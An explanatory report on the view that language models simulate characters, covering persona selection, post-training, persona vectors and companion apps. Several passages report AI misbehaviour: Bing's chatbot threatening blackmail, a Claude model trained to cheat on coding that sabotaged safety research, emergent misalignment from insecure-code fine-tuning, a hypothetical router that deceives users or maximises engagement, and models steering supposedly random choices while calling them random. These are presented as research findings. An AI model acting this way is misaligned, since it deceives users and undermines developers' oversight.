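# Language models as simulators of characters, and whether simulated interactions change what users do

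## What it means to call a language model a simulator

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a piece of text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and companion apps, which offer users a virtual friend or partner, all run on such models. One influential view is that the model is a simulator, a system that produces text by predicting what some character or process would produce next. On this view, the assistant who answers a tax question, the girlfriend in a companion app and the furious customer in a staff training exercise are all characters whose words the model generates. Writers on the subject also call these characters personas or simulacra (singular simulacrum).

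People confide in these characters, ask them for advice, fall out with them and use them to rehearse hard conversations. Describing these conversations is easier than finding out whether they change what people later do about their money, friendships or work. This report starts with how the models work, because that explains why a character can seem so steady in one conversation and act like someone else in the next.

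### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). For any sequence of tokens so far (the context), the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris", a little on "a" or "the", and almost none on "giraffe". To write a text, the software repeatedly draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

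The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers run the model over trillions of tokens of existing text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, to give the actual next token a higher probability. The usual measure of error is −log P(actual next token), which is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1, about 0.7 if it gave one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. This measure doesn't depend on whether the text is true or useful, so a model gets the same score on a blog post full of false claims as on an encyclopaedia article if it predicts both equally well.

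Pre-training produces a base model, which predicts text. Much of that text is written by people or describes them, so predicting it well takes some grasp of what these people, real or fictional, are like. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a job reference, and David writes a lukewarm one because he secretly wants the job himself. To continue such a story plausibly, a model needs some idea of what Linda knows and what David wants. The same is true of continuing a real politician's speech or an argument on a forum.

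A base model treats an instruction as text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, and the most likely continuation of "Write a poem about trees" may well be the next exercise on a school worksheet. An operator can get helpful replies without changing the model's weights by putting a short script before the user's words. The script describes a helpful assistant, gives some sample dialogue, and ends where the assistant is about to speak. The model still only predicts text, but the most likely text is now a helpful reply. Marks and colleagues mention an early version that used fourteen sample conversations.

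Developers of commercial assistants also change the model's weights through further training, called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction, with the same measure of error, on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. People rank the model's answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those rankings, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, also describes direct preference optimization, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and so needs no reward model. The resulting system writes the turns of a character called the Assistant. According to one account, the persona selection model, post-training selects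 and refines this character from among those the model learned from text.

### How a prompt narrows the range of characters

Suppose that the text so far, x, could be the work of any of several characters h. The probability of a continuation y is then a sum over those characters:

p(y | x) = Σₕ p(h | x) · p(y | x, h)

The term p(h | x) is the probability that character h is speaking, given the text so far. The term p(y | x, h) is the probability that this character would continue with y. The model's prediction is thus a blend of what each character would say, weighted by how well each fits the text. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) used a formula of this form, with "concepts" in place of characters, to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *PICLe* (2024) restated the formula for personas.

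In a simple example, a language model predicts the reply to a forum question about headaches. Only two characters ever reply there, a physician and a joker, and they are equally likely at first. The physician is four times as likely as the joker to write the reply's first sentence, so the odds move from 1:1 to 4:1, and the probability that the physician is writing is 0.8. A second sentence with the same ratio makes the odds 16:1, which raises that probability to 16/17, or about 0.94. The physician would recommend an examination next with probability 0.9, and the joker with probability 0.1. Before the reply began, the probability of that recommendation was 0.5. After two sentences it is 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1, or about 0.85.

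The joker is still possible. A single absurd sentence that is sixteen times more likely from the joker than from the physician would make the two equally probable again. The characters also don't have to start out equally probable. If the physician starts at a probability of 0.01, two sentences that are each four times more likely from the physician raise it only to 0.14, but four raise it to 0.72 and six to 0.98. The probability rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and during the quick stretch a user could easily feel that the character had suddenly become someone else.

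Mathematically, one can use the formula to split any probability over almost any set of hidden causes. The substantive claim is that characters are a good choice of hidden cause, so that a real model behaves roughly as the formula predicts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested a claim close to this one in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They filled the context of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with up to 128 exchanges in which the answers fitted a particular persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Then they measured the probability that the next yes-or-no answer would also fit the persona. This probability rose along the expected S-shaped curve as they added exchanges, and their fitted equation predicted held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98.

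The forum example overstates how much the second sentence would shift a real model's prediction. It counts the two sentences as independent evidence, each at full strength, but Bigelow and colleagues found that the weight of N examples grows more slowly than N, in proportion to N raised to the power 1 − α. If α were 0.5, two sentences would carry about 1.4 times the weight of one, and the probability of the physician would be 0.88 instead of 0.94. Their equation also compares only two possibilities at a time, such as a given persona and its absence, and they tested it only on small models. However, these models had all been through post-training, so context can evidently still shift the character after a base model has been turned into an assistant.

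Researchers can also shift the balance from inside the model with a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activity. To find it, they average the activity over text that shows a trait and subtract the average over text that does not. Adding the vector while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. In experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, this worked like changing the odds the character had before any text came in.

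### The simulator and what it simulates

The vocabulary comes from "Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. In the essay, "GPT" means any model of that family trained purely on prediction, and the model available at the time was GPT-3. AI safety theorists had for years sorted imagined future systems into types such as agents, oracles and genies. Janus compares GPT with each type and finds that it fits none of them well.

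An agent acts to bring about a goal. GPT can write the part of an agent, such as a smuggler who plans a route across a border and works out whom to bribe. But it can just as readily write the customs officer who catches him, and nothing in the system stores the smuggler's plans after the scene ends. Janus argues that predicting text well is not a goal of the model's either. An agent with that goal ought to make its text easier to predict when it can, and ought to avoid being switched off, but pre-training gives a model no reason to do either. Developers score its predictions on text that already exists, and do not let it write something and then reward the outcome.

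GPT responds to a question with a likely continuation of a document that contains it. That continuation may be a wrong answer, another question, or the rest of a story, whereas an oracle would give a true answer. The essay reports that a user got a correct answer by telling the model to simulate a much smarter version of itself. This would be odd if the model were an oracle, but it is what we would expect if the answer depends on who is supposed to be giving it.

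The genie, an AI that carries out commands, is a closer fit. OpenAI had by then fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions, and janus accepts that these resemble genies but treats responses to instructions as a small part of what such a model can write.

Janus compares a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern how a student's pen moves in an exam, but a wrong answer reflects the student's grasp of the course. In the same way, the model is a rule for how text develops, and characters develop under that rule. Beliefs, aims and mistakes belong to the characters, so a bad answer from one character is poor evidence of what the model could produce with a different prompt. Janus also argues that because prediction can be accurate about anyone, the same model can write characters with any aims, whether or not they are competent. Janus calls this the prediction orthogonality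 thesis.

The argument is strongest for the base models of 2022. RLHF rewards a model for text it has written itself, which removes one of janus's premises, and the essay leaves open how far such training moves a model away from simulation. In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves (2023) call a model trained on prediction alone a simulator and describe RLHF as building an agent on top of it. They also accept what they call the simulator hypothesis, that a model trained hard enough on prediction will simulate the processes that caused the text, including the thinking of the people who wrote it. This claim about the model's internal workings is stronger than the physics analogy requires, and critics of the simulator view dispute it. What users see in a conversation can be understood with a weaker claim, that text sampled from the model token by token develops as though some character were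 producing it.

### Role play without a script

In a paper published in *Nature* in November 2023, Shanahan and his co-authors reach a similar view from a different concern, anthropomorphism, which is the habit of attributing human qualities such as feeling or intention to a machine. Chatbots are hard to describe without words like "knows" and "wants", but those words mislead anyone who takes them literally. Shanahan and his co-authors propose keeping the words but applying them to the character that the system plays. Role play has since become a common way to describe what chatbots do.

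The operator's hidden script sets the role at first, and the conversation then adds to it. Because the script is short and the conversation can be long, the user's messages may come to outweigh the script, even if the user doesn't intend this. In February 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine threatened users with blackmail and told one that it was in love with him. Shanahan and colleagues attribute such episodes to the stories in the training text. Fiction contains many love triangles and many machines that turn on people to save themselves, so a conversation that resembles either story makes the matching lines more likely. In the formula, each turn is evidence about h, so a user whose messages keep fitting a conversation with a rejected lover makes the model more likely to reply as one.

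Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to an improviser rather than to an actor who has studied a part, and illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot given the same request may not have picked anything. It produces each answer to be consistent with the earlier ones, and every object that fits them remains possible. Suppose it has said that the object is alive, that it flies and that it is smaller than a hand. If the user then gives up and asks what the object was, the reply might be "a bee". Because no object was chosen at the start, regenerating that reply might produce "a wren" or "a butterfly", which fit the earlier answers just as well.

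The paper compares the character to the secret object in the guessing game. At any moment, many slightly different characters fit the conversation so far, and the next reply rules some of them out. A companion who mentions a childhood by the sea had no childhood at all until that sentence appeared, and a regenerated reply might have put it in the mountains. The paper concedes in a footnote that a system with a hidden monologue could write the object down at the start and stick to it. Assistants that write out reasoning before they reply can do this, and an app that stores notes about its character between sessions can keep a childhood consistent in the same way.

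Regenerating a response also helps distinguish between kinds of false statement. Repeated answers to the same question will vary if the model is making something up, but agree if it is playing an honest character with outdated information. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup, so it keeps naming France, the 2018 winners, as champions. A deceptive character may be just as consistent with any one listener, but it has to tell different stories to people who know different things, so comparing conversations can expose the deception.

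Role play can still cause harm. When it affects the world, through the user or through tools such as email, Shanahan and colleagues write that the difference between pretending to act for oneself and really doing so "starts to look a little moot". A user who is tricked into sending money loses it even if the model was only playing a swindler. Their warning is mainly about systems that can send the email or move the money themselves. A companion character in a chat window usually can't do either, so it can affect the world only through what a person decides to do.

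### Transfer, and four levels of evidence for it

A simulated relationship is a continuing exchange in which the model plays a friend, partner, confidant or other social role. Only the model's side is simulated, since the user spends real time, shares real secrets and often pays a subscription fee. Transfer is a change in what a user decides, believes or can do outside the simulated interaction, caused by that interaction. For example, a man who promises a companion character that he will ring his sister has so far acted only inside the conversation. If he then rings her, the call counts as transfer only if he would not have made it anyway.

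Studies differ a lot in how close their measurements are to life outside the conversation. Suppose a woman who has fallen out with her brother practises an apology on a model that plays him. Evidence that the practice made a difference could come at any of four levels.

1. Behaviour inside the simulation. Raters read the transcripts and find her tenth apology better than her first. She may have become better at apologising, or she may have found out what this particular character likes to hear.
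2. Beliefs or intentions stated afterwards. She fills in a questionnaire and says that she feels ready to talk to her brother and means to do it this week. People mean to do many things.
3. Later actions that the user reports. Two weeks on, she tells the researchers that she called him and that it went well. This is about the right event, but it depends on her memory, and on how far she wants to please researchers who plainly hope for a yes.
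4. Behaviour observed outside the simulation, with money or another person involved. The brother confirms the call and gives his own view of the apology. In a study of persuasion, the counterpart would be a record of a donation that actually left the participant's account.

Behaviour involving money or other people ranks at the top of the scale because it has consequences that ticking a box does not. A donor has less money afterwards, and someone who phones a brother may be hung up on. Applying the scale takes some judgement. Giving a few pence to charity is observed behaviour but may mean little, and because loneliness is a feeling, a person's own report is about as direct a measure of it as there is. For claims about what people do, though, the levels differ greatly, and a study that measures only intentions has not shown that anybody acted.

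### Why random assignment matters

Even a perfect record of behaviour does not establish what caused it, because people choose whether to use a companion app and how much. Suppose 1,000 people have access to an app that has no effect on loneliness, and 200 of them are lonely. Half of the lonely people become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the others. Of the 180 heavy users, 100 are lonely, or 56 per cent. Of the 820 light users, another 100 are lonely, or 12 per cent. In a survey, loneliness would be more than four times as common among heavy users, but only because lonely people were more likely to use the app heavily. A newspaper might mistake this difference for evidence that the app makes people lonely.

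Self-selection can also make conflict practice look more effective than it is, if most of the people who sign up have already decided to reconcile. Researchers can adjust for differences they measured, such as age or loneliness at the start, but they can't adjust for this earlier decision if they never asked about it.

Random assignment deals with this because people no longer choose whether to use the app. If researchers randomly give the app to 500 of the 1,000 people, each group will have about 100 lonely people. Other traits that might matter will also split about evenly, including those no one thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups then comes from either the app or chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce. The result also depends on what the other group receives. An app may work better than nothing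 but no better than a diary or a chatbot with a duller personality.

Random assignment prevents self-selection only in the variable that was assigned. Many trials assign people at random to a type of chatbot and then let them use it as much as they please. The comparison between types is sound, but participants choose how much they use the chatbot, so a comparison between heavy and light users within the same trial is still self-selected.

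No ethics board would let researchers assign people to talk to a character that encourages them to hurt someone, so evidence on such cases has to come from chat logs, dates, police records and court findings. These records can establish that the conversation came before the act and that the two match in detail, and sometimes the person explains the connection. But they cannot establish what that person would have done at the time without the chatbot.

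## The AI assistant as a simulated character

Most people who use a language model talk to the Assistant character, and any effect the conversation has on them comes through that character. A base model can simulate almost any character, but after post-training it produces much the same polite, knowledgeable one in millions of conversations. Researchers disagree about how deeply post-training changes the model. It may select one of the many characters the model could already simulate and refine it, or it may create something new that only talks like a character.

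Marks and colleagues lean towards the first view in their February 2026 essay, which named the persona selection model. They hold that pre-training gives a model a probability distribution over characters, including many possible versions of the Assistant, such as helpful, rude or manipulative ones. Each post-training example makes the characters who would have given that answer more probable and the rest less probable. The result is still a distribution, so the Assistant can vary between conversations. They advise predicting what an AI system will do by asking what the Assistant would do, much as a reader might ask what Hamlet would do.

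The account allows for new skills. Nobody in the training text knows the exact syntax that Anthropic's models use to call an outside tool, so a model has to learn it in post-training. Marks and colleagues treat this as the model learning one more fact about the Assistant, that it knows the syntax. They don't claim that the Assistant explains everything an AI system does, and much of the essay is about what else there might be besides the Assistant.

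They credit the idea to several earlier writers, including janus, Shanahan and the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, whose essay "the void" came out in 2025. Nostalgebraist describes the Assistant as a badly underwritten character. Developers asked models to play a helpful AI before any such AI existed, so the training text contained little about what it was like, and models had to fill the gap from science fiction and, later, from articles about earlier chatbots. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, write that earlier writers emphasized the huge range of passing characters a model can play, while later writers focus on the single character that post-training and the operator's script establish, because so much of a system's safety and usefulness depends on it.

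An experiment by Marks and colleagues fits nostalgebraist's description. They started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, then let the model continue. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories and essays about AI taking over the world. It is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that answer. The result suggests that the model draws on such writing when its role calls for a secret goal. It is not evidence that the model has one, because the researchers wrote the incriminating half of the sentence themselves. Models also show traces of human characters. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

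### Training examples as evidence about a character

In the forum example earlier, sentences in the context were evidence about who was speaking. The persona selection model applies the same rule to training. If x is a request and y is the answer on which developers train the model, then

p(h | x, y) ∝ p(h) · p(y | x, h)

so the probability of each character h changes in proportion to how likely that character was to answer x with y. The main difference is that evidence in the context disappears when the conversation ends, whereas training changes the weights and so affects every later conversation.

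Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant is either a careful coder, with a probability of 99 per cent, or a malicious one, with a probability of 1 per cent. A user asks for a simple web form, and the answer in the training data contains a hole that would let an attacker in. The malicious coder would write such code unasked 50 per cent of the time, and the careful coder would write it by accident 0.5 per cent of the time. Because the malicious coder is 100 times as likely to write it, the odds that the Assistant is malicious rise from 1:99 to 100:99, which raises the probability from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. A second such example would raise it to about 99 per cent.

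If the user had instead asked for insecure code, perhaps to show a class what it looks like, both coders would supply it. The example would then favour neither, and the malicious coder would stay at 1 per cent, even though the model may train on the same code.

The strict form of this idea holds that fine-tuning only updates probabilities in this way, so a post-trained model is still a pure predictor with a revised estimate of who is speaking. Marks and colleagues consider this too strong. Researchers who compared base models with their post-trained versions found some internal features only in the latter. These features were few, under 1 per cent in one comparison, but they often related to refusing requests or answering questions about the model's emotions. It is also unclear how much post-training can teach from scratch. Small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have gained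 abilities that their base versions lacked, while other experimenters found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in the pre-training text. The arithmetic above therefore indicates the direction in which training should push a character, but it is a poor guide to the size of the change.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence concerns models that learn one bad habit and acquire others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on simple programming tasks. A typical request asked the model to complete an unfinished program, and the training answer contained a security flaw with no mention of it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. On unrelated subjects, it also sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the programming tasks mentioned neither. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

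Marks and colleagues report a similar result from Anthropic. When the company trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. They argue that someone who cheats or plants security holes without being asked is probably malicious or subversive, so training a model on that behaviour raises the probability it assigns to the Assistant being that sort of person.

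Inoculation prompting, which prevents broad misalignment, is better evidence for the character account than the misalignment itself. Developers keep the bad answers in the training data but rewrite the requests to ask for them. Models trained on the same insecure code, now requested, did not become broadly misaligned. Explicitly asking Claude to cheat during training likewise removed the talk of world domination. If models simply learned bad behavior from bad code, changing the request should have made little difference, since the code was the same. The change makes a large difference if models learn from what the code implies about its author. Marks and colleagues compare this with the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches the child to act.

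Other experiments used harmless training data. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as though it were the nineteenth century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. They showed it no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the description alone led the model to answer in German when they told it to respond as Pangolin.

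What people write about AI may affect how AI systems behave. Tice and colleagues (2026) increased the share of pre-training text that described AI systems behaving either badly or well, and the finished assistants behaved correspondingly worse or better. But such text may not be enough by itself. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers included a character with the desired values in the training text from the start. At the end of pre-training, their model scored 52.1 per cent on the ConstitutionEval test, against 49.3 per cent for an ordinary model, a difference that chance could easily produce. Most of the difference between the two models appeared only after post-training, roughly as one would expect if pre-training supplies the characters and post-training determines which one replies.

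### Traces of characters inside the model

If post-training selects a character that the model already knew, the model's internal activity should show some sign of that character beforehand. Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for one in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, after narrow fine-tuning had made it misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Several features were more active in the misaligned versions. Strengthening the most influential one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, increased the bad behaviour, and weakening it reduced that behaviour. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. The fine-tuning had apparently made a feature that the model already used to represent such characters more active.

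Chen and colleagues (2025) generalised the finding with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Instructions in the prompt, examples in the context and fine-tuning data can all move the model along a trait's vector. This supports the comparison between training and evidence, since fine-tuning and prompting seem to act on the same internal quantity.

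Later work has traced these directions back through training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors from an early stage of pre-training and found that they still steered the fully post-trained model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers detected emotional content equally well from the internal activity of base and post-trained models. The paper counts this result as direct support for the persona selection model. It is weaker support than the persona vector result, because we would also expect it under any account in which post-training builds on pre-training, including accounts in which the Assistant is only a mask.

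Lu and colleagues studied what sets the Assistant apart from other characters a model can play. They found a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, that has the Assistant near one end, close to helpful and professional human types. When they steered models towards the other end, the models appeared to stop identifying as AI assistants. The same axis exists in the base versions of the models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant.

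Models can also move along this axis without any steering. Lu and colleagues found that certain patterns of conversation, including emotional ones, made a model drift away from the Assistant's end, and its replies became less like the Assistant's. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement or a failing marriage is therefore having the kind of conversation in which the model is most likely to drift from the character that developers tested. This drift is a change in the model and might not affect the user's later decisions, but it means that tests on short, businesslike exchanges may not show how the model behaves with a lonely person who turns to it for company.

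All this evidence may make the theory look somewhat stronger than it is. Marks and colleagues point out that features inherited from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than those created by post-training. If so, researchers who study the features they can understand will find more continuity than there is.

### An alien, a router or a neutral engine

Even if the Assistant is a character, something other than the character might be pursuing goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this, with the masked shoggoth at one end. On this view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the model itself is an agent with alien aims and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. The shoggoth could distort the Assistant's lines or drop the part, much as an actor who wanted better pay could have Hamlet argue for higher wages in the middle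 of a soliloquy. People could not predict this from knowing the Assistant's character.

The view at the other end is that the model is a neutral engine, like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. Only the characters have goals, and janus compares the model to the laws of physics. A weaker version accepts that post-training can add simple machinery, such as a filter that blocks sexual content in any character's output.

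The router, a mechanism that chooses which character speaks, falls between the two. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who trains an assistant to keep users engaged, as makers of companion apps might. The model could learn to maintain several personalities, such as a good listener, a joker and a flirt, continually estimate how likely the user is to be getting bored, and switch personalities when that estimate rises too high. None of these personalities needs to want the user's attention. Each could be sincere, so interviewing them one by one might not reveal that the system as a whole works to keep the user talking.

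A router could deceive people in the same way. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The user gets the same false impression either way, but a test that looks for signs of lying would find none in Bob.

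Marks and colleagues expect a router to be crude compared with the characters it selects, and to pursue a goal that is easy to guess from the training, such as engagement. Each reply would still come from some recognisable character. They describe the router as a possibility and don't report finding one in a working product.

They give two reasons to expect that characters account for most of the assistant's behaviour. First, pre-training has already given the model a flexible ability to simulate people who pursue goals, and post-training mostly reinforces behaviour that a helpful and knowledgeable person might show. Adapting that ability is easier than building a new one, much as evolution reshaped the same forelimb bones into different limbs. Second, post-trained models tend to return to plain text prediction outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about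 cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it treated the request as a line in a programmer's notebook file and continued with the file's technical settings. An agent with settled aims of its own would presumably show them at least occasionally in such cases.

### The coin that comes up heads

One experiment found the Assistant's preferences in the words the model predicted for the user, where they should not have appeared. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that offers the model two tasks and leaves the choice to a coin flip. In one version, heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the user reports how the coin landed. Since the next word is still the user's, a neutral predictor should find heads and tails about equally likely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued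 with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.

They repeated this for every pairing of five tasks that Claude likes with five that it dislikes, and ran each pairing again with the sides of the coin swapped, which made 50 versions. The post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it liked, while its base model gave the two outcomes about even chances.

So the Assistant's preferences affect words that the Assistant doesn't say. This rules out the simplest version of the simulator view, in which post-training changes one character and leaves the engine unchanged. Several explanations remain. The whole model may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as in the shoggoth view. It may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. Or the other characters, including the user, may take on some of the Assistant's traits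 while the engine stays neutral.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on freely available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 100 pairs of harmless and harmful tasks in four arrangements each. Base models gave the two outcomes nearly equal probability. Among post-trained models, the probability of the harmless outcome generally rose with model size. It was about 83 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 54 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One small Gemma model gave the harmful outcome a slightly higher probability, and Nguyen has no explanation for this.

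Nguyen also tracked when the tilt appears during training, using the OLMo models, whose developers release a copy from each stage. In the chat version, the tilt appeared mainly during direct preference optimization on pairs of chat replies. A version built for reasoning also went through direct preference optimization, but on pairs that contrasted strong and weak reasoning, and it showed no tilt at any stage. Judgements about how an assistant should behave seem to produce the tilt, although two separately trained models are weak evidence for this.

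Nguyen considers whether the models favour the harmless outcome because of what post-training taught them about users, and finds that this should have the opposite effect. Safety training includes many harmful requests, so a model that learned about users from it should give harmful requests a higher probability. Nguyen also tested models that other researchers had made misaligned by training them on bad advice. The users in that training data asked harmless questions, yet training on bad sports or financial advice lowered the small Llama model's probability for the harmless outcome to between 41 and 43 per cent, so that it favoured the harmful task. The larger Qwen models still favoured the harmless task, but less strongly. The probabilities that models give to the coin's outcomes therefore appear to depend on the Assistant's character, including when that character is misaligned.

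Nguyen acknowledges that this still leaves the main question open. The results would look the same whether a character's traits were spilling over into a neutral predictor or the predictor had acquired preferences of its own. Nguyen proposes training models into several distinct characters and checking whether the coin results change to match each one.

When an assistant biases a random choice in its own turns, a character with preferences is enough to explain it. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers asked models to choose at random between leisure activities for a user. The models steered towards the activities they preferred and presented the choice as random. When the researchers gave them a clock as a source of randomness, the models often read the time before deciding how it would determine the choice, and the correlation between preference and outcome was 0.53. It fell to 0.14 when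 the models had a tool that returned the result of a fair coin flip. This matters more directly to users than the broken-off message does, because someone who wants a small decision made by chance may be getting the Assistant's preference instead.

### Objections to the simulator view

Some critics doubt that language models simulate anything. An engineer's simulation of a bridge updates the bridge's state from one moment to the next, whereas a language model predicts a token and then runs again on the slightly longer text. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) argues that a lasting conversational partner is an illusion because so little connects one run to the next beyond the transcript and the weights.

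Beckmann and Butlin respond to Birch by describing how the model works. A model keeps intermediate results for every earlier token, and each new prediction draws on them through a component called attention. By their count, after 100 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's next prediction draws on 64,000 such links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. The model is therefore working with a detailed interpretation of the conversation as well as its words. This reply shows less than the figures suggest, because the stored results follow from the text and the weights, and deleting and recomputing them wouldn't change the next prediction. The reply also doesn't show that the interpretation includes a character. The persona vectors are better evidence of that. The weaker claim, that the text develops as though a character were producing it, still stands even if Birch is right.

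A more damaging complaint is that the account explains results after the fact but predicts few exactly. The example of the two coders gave a clear answer because it left out careless programmers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the careful coder starts at 89 per cent, a careless one at 10 and the malicious one at 1, and that the careless coder would write the insecure form with probability 0.25. After one example, the malicious coder rises to about 15 per cent and the careless one to 73, so the model should mostly become sloppy. If Betley and colleagues had found no emergent misalignment, a defender could have said that careless programmers are common and malicious ones rare, and counted that result as a success too.

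Training on an example makes a character more probable if he was more likely than the average character to write it. The simulated-character account therefore predicts some increase in malice over the original model when the examples are insecure code, and these models do occasionally give misaligned answers. Many of the planted security holes also look too blatant to be honest carelessness. With the bird names, the opposite result would be even harder to explain, because it would take a strange theory of people to predict that antique vocabulary makes a speaker more modern. But the account cannot predict the size of any of these effects until someone measures how probable each character is under a particular model.

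More exact regularities do exist. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to flatter users who asked legal or medical questions. A further model then judged how often each gave unsafe or flattering answers on other subjects. The two rates followed a simple rule:

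Φ⁻¹(rate on other subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on trained subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.5, a rise in a model's unsafe answers from 50 to 84 per cent on medicine would correspond to a rise from 31 to 50 per cent on home repairs. For each pair of subjects, one line fitted all five models fairly well. Lines fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth very well for flattery, explaining a median of 94 per cent of the variation, and less well for unsafe advice, where the median was 67 per cent.

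This orderly spread of a trait between subjects fits the idea that training changes a character. However, Mukherjee and colleagues got their lines from measurements, not from a theory of characters. They also found that unsafe behaviour spread less when they trained only the model's last few layers, the final steps of its computation, which the persona selection model gives no reason to expect. Flattery, by contrast, spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. A model that learned to flatter people about their legal problems flattered them about money and sport at nearly the same rate.

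Models also make mistakes that no person would make. Some have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, correctly concluded in its private reasoning that it was, but answered no, then apologised and said yes. Marks and colleagues reply that a character's mistake can come from its author. If someone in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may not know the correct temperature. Similarly, a model may be trying to write a competent Assistant and failing. They suggest that Haiku had combined two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who says no to simple sums because they look like trick questions and one who knows the answer.

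That explanation is plausible case by case, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since human behaviour is taken as support and inhuman behaviour is put down to bad writing. Marks and colleagues say that text in a character's lines would count against the theory if it served some purpose other than portraying the character. A novelist who hid coded messages in a story's digits would be writing such text. Mistakes with spelling and decimals show no such purpose, but they do limit what a user can infer from the character, because an Assistant that sounds like a careful accountant may still get a sum wrong in a way that no accountant would.

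The last objection is that the character account may fit future models less well. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour with no characters to draw on, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without seeing any human games. As reinforcement learning makes up more of a language model's training, there is less reason to expect the model to resemble anyone in its pre-training text. Marks and colleagues accept that large increases in post-training could create goals that do not belong to any character, particularly if models learn to do things that no person does, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor readings. The Assistant might also remain but change beyond recognition.

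Against this, they note that post-training grew substantially during 2025, yet the persona selection model did not seem to them to predict behaviour any worse by the end of the year. They present this as an impression, and it was formed inside one company. They add that each new model also trains on what people have written about earlier chatbots. The character Nostalgebraist described as underwritten is therefore becoming more detailed, so future training may build on an existing AI character, whereas the first developers had to invent one.

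## How companion characters behave

In companion apps, the model plays a character other than the Assistant. Replika, which Luka launched in 2017, gives each user one companion, who can be a friend or, for paying users, a boyfriend or girlfriend. Character.AI offers millions of characters that its users have written.

### Building a companion

Before each reply, a companion app typically assembles one text for the model to continue. Suppose the character is Mira, a painter. The text opens by describing her, perhaps as a warm person who likes to tease and hates being alone. It then gives notes the app saved from earlier sessions, such as the user's name and his sister's illness, followed by the latest messages. The model can process only a limited amount of text, so the app eventually drops or summarises old messages. Mira's replies can then draw on those messages only through the saved notes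 or summaries.

The description sets the starting odds for the conversation. Lu and colleagues found that emotional talk can make a model drift away from the Assistant, but a description like Mira's probably puts the model some way from the Assistant before the user types anything.

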